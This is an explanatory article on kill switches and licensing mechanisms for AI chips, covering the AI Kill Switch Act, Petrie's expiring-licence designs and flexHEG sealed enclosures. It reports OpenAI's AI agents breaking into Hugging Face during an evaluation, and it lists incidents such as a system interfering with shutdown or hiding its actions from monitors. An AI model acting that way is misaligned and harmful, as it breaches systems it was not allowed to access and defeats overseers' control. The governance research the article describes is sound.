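# Kill switches built into AI chips, and whether small models on consumer hardware can be limited

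## What a chip kill switch is, and which machines run AI

A chip kill switch is a function in a computer chip that stops or cripples the chip when an outside authority decides it should no longer work. Since 2024, researchers have proposed such switches for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, is an early and detailed proposal. It was meant to enforce American export controls in the near term and to support international agreements on AI later. Such proposals concern the expensive chips in data centres. AI models also run on gaming cards, laptops and phones, which no company or government centrally controls, so the value of a switch in data-centre chips depends partly on what people can do without those chips.

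### The chips and the work they do

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer combines them with an input, through a great many multiplications and additions, to produce an output. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images, suit this work because they do many small calculations at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to researchers' first use of GPUs for training, around 2010 to 2012. Chip makers now sell GPUs and other chips specifically for AI in data centres. A chip built for AI arithmetic is called an accelerator, or AI chip.

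Consumer hardware means the gaming cards, laptops, desktops and phones that the public can buy. The line between consumer hardware and accelerators is blurry, because a gaming card is also a GPU. It differs from a data-centre GPU mainly in having less memory, slower links to other chips and a much lower price. American export controls of 2022 and 2023 targeted data-centre chips and made exceptions for consumer ones, though Sastry and colleagues warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough for uses the controls were meant to prevent.

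To train a model, a program repeatedly feeds it data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights. Developers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. An American executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. A data-centre GPU of that time performed roughly 10^15 operations per second at best, so one GPU would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand would need about four months at full speed, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. This is why frontier models, the most capable of their day, need so many chips. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues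 cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest size class existed in 2023.

Inference means running a finished model, and a single use takes very little computation compared with training. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one), a typical language model performs about two operations for each weight it uses. A small model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, which one gaming graphics card can do in a small fraction of a second. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without any contact with its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with a suitable device can run it.

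Inference still takes a lot of computing in total, because a company that serves millions of people runs many copies of a model at once. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI computing now goes to inference, and Amazon's cloud division has put the share at 90% of its own workload. The strongest models are also too large for one consumer device. But Sastry and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a single copy of a smaller model.

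### Firmware, signatures and attestation

A switch inside a chip needs its own software. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts its hardware and keeps it running. On a GPU, it manages functions such as power and clock speed. Manufacturers can usually update firmware after sale, so some proposals would add a kill switch to existing chips this way. However, an owner who could install other firmware could remove the switch.

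Chip makers guard against that with digital signatures. The signer has two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message and that nobody has changed the message since. Forging a signature without the private key is practically impossible. A chip maker can therefore fix its public key in the hardware and design the chip to load only firmware with a valid signature. CNAS cites a similar arrangement in the iPhone, where mechanisms on the chip keep unauthorised applications off the phone.

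In attestation, the chip itself signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, using a private key it holds. A remote checker verifies the signature with the chip's public key and compares the software with an approved version. The checker first sends a new random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that the owner cannot pass off an old statement as a new one. Google already checks the chips in its data centres remotely in a similar way. The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracts it can sign false statements on another machine.

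### Four things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" for several things that have little in common technically. For example, Axios' September 2026 news survey, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, covered both AI companies' own emergency procedures and the CNAS chip.

Those emergency procedures are part of a developer's ability to shut down its own hosted model. When people use a model over the internet, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can block a user, halt the model or withdraw it. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This kind of shutdown requires no special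 feature in the chips, which can go straight on to other work. It does not affect copies of the weights that someone has stolen or downloaded.

A remote "off" command goes to the chip itself. An authority sends a signed message, and the chip verifies the signature and stops, whichever model it was running. This works only if the message arrives, so an owner who expects the command can keep using the chip by disconnecting it from the internet or filtering its traffic.

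A dead-man's switch stops the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. The name comes from railways, where a train brakes if the driver lets go of a control. The permission is a licence, a signed digital message that allows the chip a set amount of further work, and whoever holds the signing keys is the authoriser. An owner can't keep the chip running by blocking the authoriser's messages, because the last licence will run out. But a network fault or an error by the authoriser can also stop an honest owner's chip. CNAS's "operating license" is a switch of this type, as are most of the serious engineering proposals.

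A throttle slows or restricts a chip without stopping it. It might cap how fast the chip calculates or exchanges data with other chips, so that the owner can still run a modest model but cannot usefully combine thousands of chips for training. An authority could impose a throttle by command or let it take effect when a licence lapses. Developers can also throttle a hosted model by giving it fewer chips or answering fewer requests.

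### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American bill with "kill switch" in its title concerns hosted models only. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version.

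The department could also issue emergency orders after a "covered incident". The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order and go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. Anadolu Agency noted that officials would not be able to shut systems down themselves and would have no direct access to developers'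 servers. The company would carry out the order, and officials would check afterwards.

Coverage depends on two tests of size:

- The computing power used to develop the system would have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company, together with its affiliates, took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill also covers a company only if it operates the system and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. It exempts anyone who operates or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A person running a downloaded model at home is therefore outside the bill for several reasons. The department would revisit the definitions every year and must consider how a developer makes its weights available, so the bill's coverage could change. But even if a rule required it, a company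 could not switch off copies on other people's computers. When Lieu argued for urgency in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he was referring to "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer does not release.

The bill does not require chip makers to build a switch or anything else into their chips. Its only mention of throttling "compute allocation" refers to something a company can do with its ordinary management software.

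Critics of the bill doubt that it would work even for hosted models. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also argued that companies might treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need, and that a power to switch off information systems is dangerous if officials abuse it. The dates count against another concern Reason reported, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight before OpenAI identified its models' part in it. A better objection is that the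 bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to outside users.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. A similar Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would also leave developers in control of the switch. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected that the mandate was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

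### Where the idea of a switch in the chip came from

The chip proposals began as a response to problems with American export controls. In their January 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers were concerned that smugglers were already getting AI chips past the controls, and that ever broader controls would hurt American chip firms. To enforce the conditions of sale, they proposed putting a hardened security module in each data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, it held a current one. If an owner was found to have acquired the chip illegally, the authoriser could decline to renew its licence.

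RAND, an American research institute, published an analysis of hardware-enabled mechanisms in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports RAND's observation that the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American firm NVIDIA, already has counters that record operations and data traffic, and that designers could add logic to hold those counts to a maximum set by a licence. Sastry and colleagues followed in February 2024 with a broader study that listed remote enforcement through hardware among several possible policies. They did not all want remote enforcement, and say they differ significantly over which of the policies would be desirable. In April, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a design for existing chips that would disable a chip without an up-to-date licence from a regulator.

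The argument for controlling AI through chips is that chips are physical objects. People can copy the data and algorithms used in training, and the weights it produces, at almost no cost, and withdrawing the originals does not remove the copies. A chip can be in only one place, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity. Officials can count chips and measure their capabilities. Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they draw so much power, although Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some data centres might be underground or inside other industrial sites.

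Very few firms make data-centre AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could supply. A handful of governments could therefore have a kill switch built into nearly every new chip of this class, if they agreed to. Ansari argues that this opportunity is narrowing.

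The same reasoning supports switches in consumer hardware much less, because that hardware is spread among a huge number of owners who mostly use it for things other than AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy. CNAS would focus on data-centre chips and considers limited mechanisms for consumer GPUs only in case the United States brings those GPUs under export control.

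Congress has so far shown more interest in where chips go than in switching them off. In early December 2026, its leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Engineers came late to the subject. Ansari complains that policy papers refer to "hardware kill switches" without establishing whether anyone can build them, at what cost, how soon and against what sort of attacker.

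## Licences that expire, in firmware and in dedicated circuits

An "off" command cannot reliably reach a smuggled chip that its owner keeps offline and shielded from radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore starts from the dead-man's switch, which turns the chip off if the authoriser stops issuing licences.

This kind of switch is slow, because a chip can keep working until it has used up its last licence, even after the authoriser has decided to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce the wait, but owners would have to renew them more often, and a broken connection would stop honest owners' chips sooner. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a data centre that loses its connection has time to get new ones by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. The method therefore suits stolen chips better than emergencies that need a response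 within minutes.

### One licence cycle

The chip's owner carries every message between the chip and the authoriser, and may be the person whom the authoriser wants to stop. Petrie's design deals with this by using a nonce, a number that the switch accepts only once. The cycle runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, and the circuits that the switch controls do not work.
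2. The switch generates a random nonce, and the owner's computer sends it to the authoriser as a request for a licence.
3. If the authoriser approves the request, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The switch checks the signature with the authoriser's public key, which the chip maker has built into the hardware. It also checks that the licence is for the nonce it has just generated.
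5. If the licence passes both checks, the switch raises the allowance by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the switch controls.
7. At zero, those circuits halt until the switch has accepted another licence.

An owner cannot forge a licence without the private key. An old licence cannot be reused because the switch has a new nonce by then, and a copy does not work on another chip because that chip has a different nonce. Blocking or altering the messages only leaves the chip without a licence. The cycle therefore does not depend on a secure network or a trustworthy computer. Setting a clock back does not help the owner either, because the allowance counts operations, not hours.

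The chip checks each licence itself, so it doesn't need a permanent connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, notes that owners of disconnected machines could renew their licences by physical delivery.

The chip checks only the signature, not how the authoriser reached its decision. For example, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent contribute for or against its continued operation, and that a signed licence release computing power if support is broad enough. The same hardware would work equally well if a single ministry made the decision. A random nonce also does not identify the chip that produced it. An approved company could submit nonces from smuggled chips as its own, unless the authoriser compared the number of requests with the number of chips it had approved, or also required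 attestation.

### Offline licensing in firmware

The quickest way to add a switch is to write it into firmware. RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, co-written by Gabriel Kulp, called such a scheme "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further and divides a licensing system into the licence itself, a meter and a throttling action.

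The meter measures how much work the chip has done. It could track clock cycles, running time, energy, multiplications or data moving to and from memory, and modern GPUs already record many of these. The choice affects what a licence restricts. A limit on arithmetic would apply to nearly everything an AI model does, whereas a limit on data moving between chips would mainly affect work that spans many chips, such as training a large model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that measuring several quantities could make tampering harder, because the readings should agree.

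In RAND's scheme, as Ansari reports, a GPU without a valid licence is throttled to 1% of its computing performance. This would nearly stop training, since an owner would need a hundred throttled chips to do the work of one unthrottled chip. It matters less to someone running a small model. A chip that normally performs 10^15 operations a second would still perform 10^13, enough for a model with 8 billion weights to produce about 600 tokens a second, provided the throttle does not also slow the chip's memory.

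Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal firmware version in which an unlicensed chip does no computing. The design normally works without a nonce. Each licence contains the chip's device ID, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, and the regulator signs all of it. The paper's example permits 10^15 cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

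When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. It checks that the device ID is correct, that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is valid. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip maker's signature on the firmware protects that key from changes. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, then lets the chip work while counting down the cycles. Petrie expected this to be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing.

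Since each licence names its chip, the regulator can issue several in advance. The owner of a disconnected data centre only has to send a list of device IDs, which Petrie thinks could be emailed. But owners could save up licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Before sending more, the regulator might therefore demand attested proof that a chip had used its earlier licences.

The scheme also fails if an owner can return the chip's memory to an earlier state, because the firmware would then accept the same licence again. Petrie prefers to record licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that the firmware can blow but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and used one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the fuses to last five years. Frequent restarts would use up the fuses faster, since the chip loses whatever remains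 of a licence when the power goes off. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes a new request with random data at each start, similar to the nonce method in the 2025 design.

The H100 appears to have the necessary security features. Petrie cites a product brief in which NVIDIA describes secure boot, which checks the GPU's firmware before it runs, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older signed version that lacks the licence check. Rollback protection depends on a stored version number that can only increase, so Petrie infers that the chip has memory that an owner cannot easily rewrite, but could not establish how much of it was free. Ansari, citing RAND's report, adds that NVIDIA fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at the factory and that the chip can produce attestation reports. The chip's existing performance counters could serve as a meter,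 but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the least secure of the proposed ways to meter a chip with a hostile owner.

In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a robust firmware version would take six months to develop. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that offline licensing did not exist on current hardware, and that nobody could add it to chips already in use unless those chips already had certain firmware. NVIDIA has released management software that shows data-centre operators where their GPUs are and how they are performing. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this software cannot disable a GPU, because NVIDIA wanted to avoid suspicions of a kill switch.

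Some supporters of firmware licensing ask for only partial protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends adding licensing and attestation to export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but describes such features as "not intended to achieve perfect security". Partial protection is a reasonable standard for smuggling, where each disabled chip is a gain. An international agreement to stop a particular training run would need stronger protection, because a few thousand unlocked chips might be enough to break it.

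### Intel On Demand as a precedent

CNAS compared operating licences for chips to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some companies already used similar licences for hardware. The usual example is Intel On Demand, and RAND likened its own scheme to it. Ansari described Intel On Demand as commercially viable in April 2026, although Intel had apparently abandoned it by then.

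Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors contained extra circuits for jobs such as moving and analysing data, which stayed off until the customer bought a licence. Customers could pay once for permanent use or pay by usage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, many objected to paying for circuits already inside a processor they had bought. TechSpot reports that work on the supporting software ended on 10 November 2025, when Intel archived its public repository. Intel also removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature, and that Intel had once sold a similar upgrade for a cheap Pentium.

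On Demand is good evidence that a large chip maker can sell processors whose circuits respond to licences, but poor evidence that customers will accept them. Intel's licences only added optional features, and the processor worked without them. With a kill switch, a failed renewal could disable the whole chip, so buyers would have more reason to object, unless a licence let them buy chips that export controls would otherwise deny them.

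### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware switch depends on a few components, such as the one that checks the firmware at start-up, so a skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory could concentrate on one of them. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each has its own nonce generator, signature checker and allowance counter, and runs the licence cycle independently.

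Each block also does a small piece of the chip's ordinary work, which Petrie calls essential logic. Some blocks might add numbers, and others might direct data, sending a packet left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When a block's allowance runs out, that work stops, and calculations that depend on it fail. The chip has no single "licensed" signal, so an attacker cannot unlock it by faking one.

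Designers could place the blocks in parts of the chip where a small delay does no harm, but they would have to make sure that no useful path avoided the blocks altogether. An ordinary controller on the chip could collect the nonces and distribute the licences. It would need little protection, because each block checks what it receives.

Signature checking takes up most of a block. Petrie relies on a published circuit for the widely used Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, this makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie gives the same percentage for the chip's area, which assumes that these transistors take up as much room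 as the average one.

The nonces have 128 binary digits, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. An old licence would become useful again if a block happened to repeat a nonce that the authoriser had already approved. Suppose that a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years:

10^4 blocks × 10^6 chips × 2 licences × 1,825 days ≈ 3.65 × 10^13 licences

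The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is 3.65 × 10^13 divided by 3.4 × 10^38, or about 1 in 10^25. Petrie's paper gives the same result, although its printed calculation uses 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make the chance ten times smaller. Even an owner who could generate a billion nonces a second would wait roughly 300 million years for one match, which would unlock one block. These figures assume the nonces are truly random. If an owner could push a generator towards particular values, repeats would become much more likely, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

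### How redundancy helps the defender

Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to succeed. To use the chip, an attacker has to get past a great many blocks without damaging the ordinary work that each one does. A physical method that succeeded on 99.9% of blocks would have a 0.999^10,000 chance, or about 1 in 22,000, of succeeding on all 10,000. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design could meet it even if a laboratory unlocked a few.

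The argument is weaker if the attacker can leave some blocks locked. Petrie writes in one place of defeating every block and in another of defeating most of them. The method in the example would leave about ten blocks locked on each chip, and the effect would depend on what those blocks controlled. Chip makers regularly sell processors with faulty sections switched off, so an owner might be able to work around a few locked blocks. The protection therefore depends as much on the layout of the blocks as on their number.

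The blocks must also fail independently. A stolen signing key would unlock all of them, and so would a design mistake that let any block accept a false licence. Adding more copies of the same block does not protect against either.

Redundancy also raises the risk that a defective block will keep an honest owner from using the chip. If one block in a million were defective, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one defective block. Petrie acknowledges this risk, but expects the methods that chip makers already use for other components to keep it down.

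### Blocks with different weaknesses

Petrie would put several block designs on the same chip to protect against a flaw common to all blocks. In one design, each block combines a permanent ID with a count of the licences it has used to make a nonce that never repeats. This requires no random numbers, so a faulty random-number generator would not affect the block. The block keeps the count by setting one antifuse, a link that a high voltage joins permanently, for each licence. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. The high voltage comes from outside the block, so an owner who disabled its source might stop the count from rising and reuse a licence.

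Another design avoids public keys because quantum computers may one day break ECDSA and similar methods. The block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key, which the authoriser uses with a standard cipher, AES-256, to answer the block's random nonce. The drawback is that an owner could try to extract the secret from the chip, whereas a block with only a public key stores no secret. Petrie recommends a different key for each block, so that extracting one does not unlock the others. If all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips were of this type, the authoriser would have to guard 10 billion keys, or about 320 gigabytes.

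A block can work without cryptography. In Petrie's example, the chip maker stores 10,000 random binary digits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the digits at those positions. An observer learns up to 50 digits from each licence, so licences would be monthly. After about 100 licences, enough for five years with some restarts, the observer might know half of the digits. A new nonce would then typically select 25 positions the observer doesn't know, leaving about 34 million (2^25) possible combinations. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year.

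That estimate holds only if the owner cannot keep requesting new nonces until an easy one appears. With half the digits known, about one nonce in 6,500 would leave 12 or fewer to guess. Trying every combination of 12 digits takes little more than an hour at one guess a second. The block would therefore have to keep the same nonce until it received a valid licence or the chip restarted. A restart would give every such block on the chip a new nonce at once, so the owner could not wait for an easy one on each block separately.

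### From design to working hardware

The blocks would send a lot of data out of a data centre. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes in each cycle. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what 1,000 blocks would send.) For 100,000 chips this comes to 16 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator could not easily tell whether altered chips were using the nonces to leak secrets. Petrie recognises that this may be a problem, especially for data centres whose operators keep them off the internet.

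The authoriser's workload would also grow. At two licences per block per day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 230,000 signatures a second. Licensing whole chips at the same rate, as in the firmware design, would need about 23. The unsolved problems that O'Gara and colleagues list include handling licences for hundreds of thousands of chips and deciding how much work each licence should permit.

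Only the companies that design accelerators could add the blocks, and Petrie expects this to take considerable work, particularly in laying out the circuits. New chips would then take years to replace the old ones. Other governments and companies would also want assurance that the blocks contained no hidden way to disable or spy on their chips. Petrie suggests independent audits of the design, then dismantling and imaging a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

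Petrie's paper presents no prototype. Ansari categorises embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, write that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still at the policy stage. They also object that shutting down a whole chip stops any harmless work it is doing, which makes a shutdown hard to justify when officials are unsure whether a threat is real.

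In related work, *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working gate that controls access to a small AI accelerator on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its instructions and a sequence number together, using a key that the main processor's software does not have. The gate holds back the whole job until the check is complete, accepts only a sequence number higher than the last one accepted, and marks the approval as used before starting the accelerator. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. The check added about 10 microseconds per job, or about 2 milliseconds for each 210-job pass of the model.

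El-Hadedy's gate checks approvals in hardware and prevents their reuse, both of which a licence switch needs. But it was built to stop faulty or hostile software, and the tests did not cover an owner who attacks the chip physically. Whoever controls resets must also be trusted, because a reset erases the key and the record of used approvals. After a reset, Petrie's blocks would instead start with no allowance and require a licence for a new nonce.

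## Sealed enclosures, networking limits and throttles

A licence switch either lets a chip work or stops it, whatever the chip is doing. Researchers have also proposed finer controls that would hold chips to an agreed rule, keep them out of large clusters or slow particular kinds of work.

### A guard processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious of these proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, proposed by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It also required that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

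*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents flexHEG, a design developed for ARIA, a British government research funder, and intended for international agreements. Rival governments might accept limits on AI if they could check each other's compliance, but they would not want foreign inspectors to see how their models work. In flexHEG, a device attached to each chip checks compliance and reports only the result.

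The device, called a guarantee processor, is a small general-purpose computer with a published design, so that every party can examine it for hidden functions. It shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory, and it can read the data and instructions that go in and out. After checking them, it can sign a short statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train.

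*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours a version with an "interlock", a component on the only route by which data can enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock can enforce a rule by refusing to pass data. It can also work without access to the accelerator's internal design, so the chip's designer would have to share less information. The paper prefers to place the interlock in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre operators can already replace this part with another maker's version. Traffic on the faster direct links between neighbouring chips bypasses the controller, so those chips would have to share an enclosure or have their direct links guarded separately.

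Sensors in the enclosure detect tampering. A fine wire mesh in the wall, for example, changes its electrical resistance if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect a break-in, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs its statements. It can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne also discuss cruder methods, such as a high-voltage discharge or a layer of material that burns through the chip. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

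Seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough if inspectors can visit and only want to know what a chip has done. A promise about future use needs a self-disabling enclosure, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly does not mind leaving evidence of tampering.

A sealed box makes a data centre harder to run. A modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening that someone could reach through with tools. Nobody can open the box to replace a failed chip. A box that holds many accelerators is easier to design but more likely to contain a failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start.

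### Counting the operations behind a model

A limit on training needs a count across many chips. Each chip in a large run performs ordinary multiplications, and a developer could describe one large run as several small, unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to make the count travel with the data:

1. Each accelerator restarts, which clears its old data, and its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
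2. The interlock counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log. This lists every accelerator that could have contributed to the data, with the latest count it has for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. Where an accelerator is already listed, it keeps the higher count.

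The entries in a chip's log add up to the number of operations that could have influenced the data on that chip. Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A kept only a running total, it would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Its log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

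A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. If the agreed limit were 10^26 FLOP, the interlocks would halt the run when their logs reached that total. A finished model would come out of the system with a signed certificate of its FLOP count.

The count only estimates the training that went into a model. It includes everything a contributing chip has done since its last restart, even unrelated work, and it can miss work whose results the chip never sent on.

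Data from outside is a bigger problem. A developer could take a half-trained model out of the system, then bring it back as "training data" with no record of its earlier training. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to approve large imports, or make the developer wait before using them. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, and the nine waits between them would total over two years. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter immediately, but the interlocks would track the total so that a developer could not bring in a model in pieces.

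Total FLOP is one of the easier things to check. To verify how a developer trained a model, the guarantee processors would need a record of each operation and each movement of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that every accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes a second to this record. A million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write, so the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves. Even a complete record would not reveal the purpose of the work. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

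### Agreeing on the rules, and building a prototype

The rules are software, so whoever can update them controls the chip. The guarantee processor would accept an update only with valid signatures from enough of the parties named in advance, for instance five governments out of seven. A minor adjustment might need fewer signatures than a new set of rules. Owners could ignore an update they disliked, so Petrie and Aarne would also make the chip depend on expiring licences. Each licence would state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. A flexHEG that enforces rules this way therefore contains a dead-man's switch, which a flexHEG that only verifies claims does not need.

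The parties could also agree on some uses that no later update could forbid. This would protect owners if the signatories changed their minds, but nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent part without the owners' cooperation.

A flexHEG prototype was already taking detailed measurements of a chip's power use when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Such readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, and they can help distinguish one kind of workload from another. But measuring power does not test the interlock or the enclosure, which are the parts that would make a rule binding.

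Some of the other parts are sold commercially. The H100 can encrypt the data it exchanges with its server's main processor, and IBM sells sealed cryptographic devices with the highest American rating for physical security. IBM's devices have to remove much less heat than an accelerator's enclosure would, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best current enclosures.

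### Limiting how many chips can work together

A fixed set is a simpler restriction that limits the size of a cluster, regardless of what it computes. The chips in an approved group, or pod, exchange data at full speed, but their links to anything outside the pod are very slow. Sastry and colleagues described the approach in February 2024, and the name "fixed set" comes from RAND's report of that year.

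The restriction works because frontier training needs so many chips. A pod of 256 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same pod could serve a finished model or train a small one at full speed. RAND also aimed to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer", as quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and connected them for AI training, against NVIDIA's terms.

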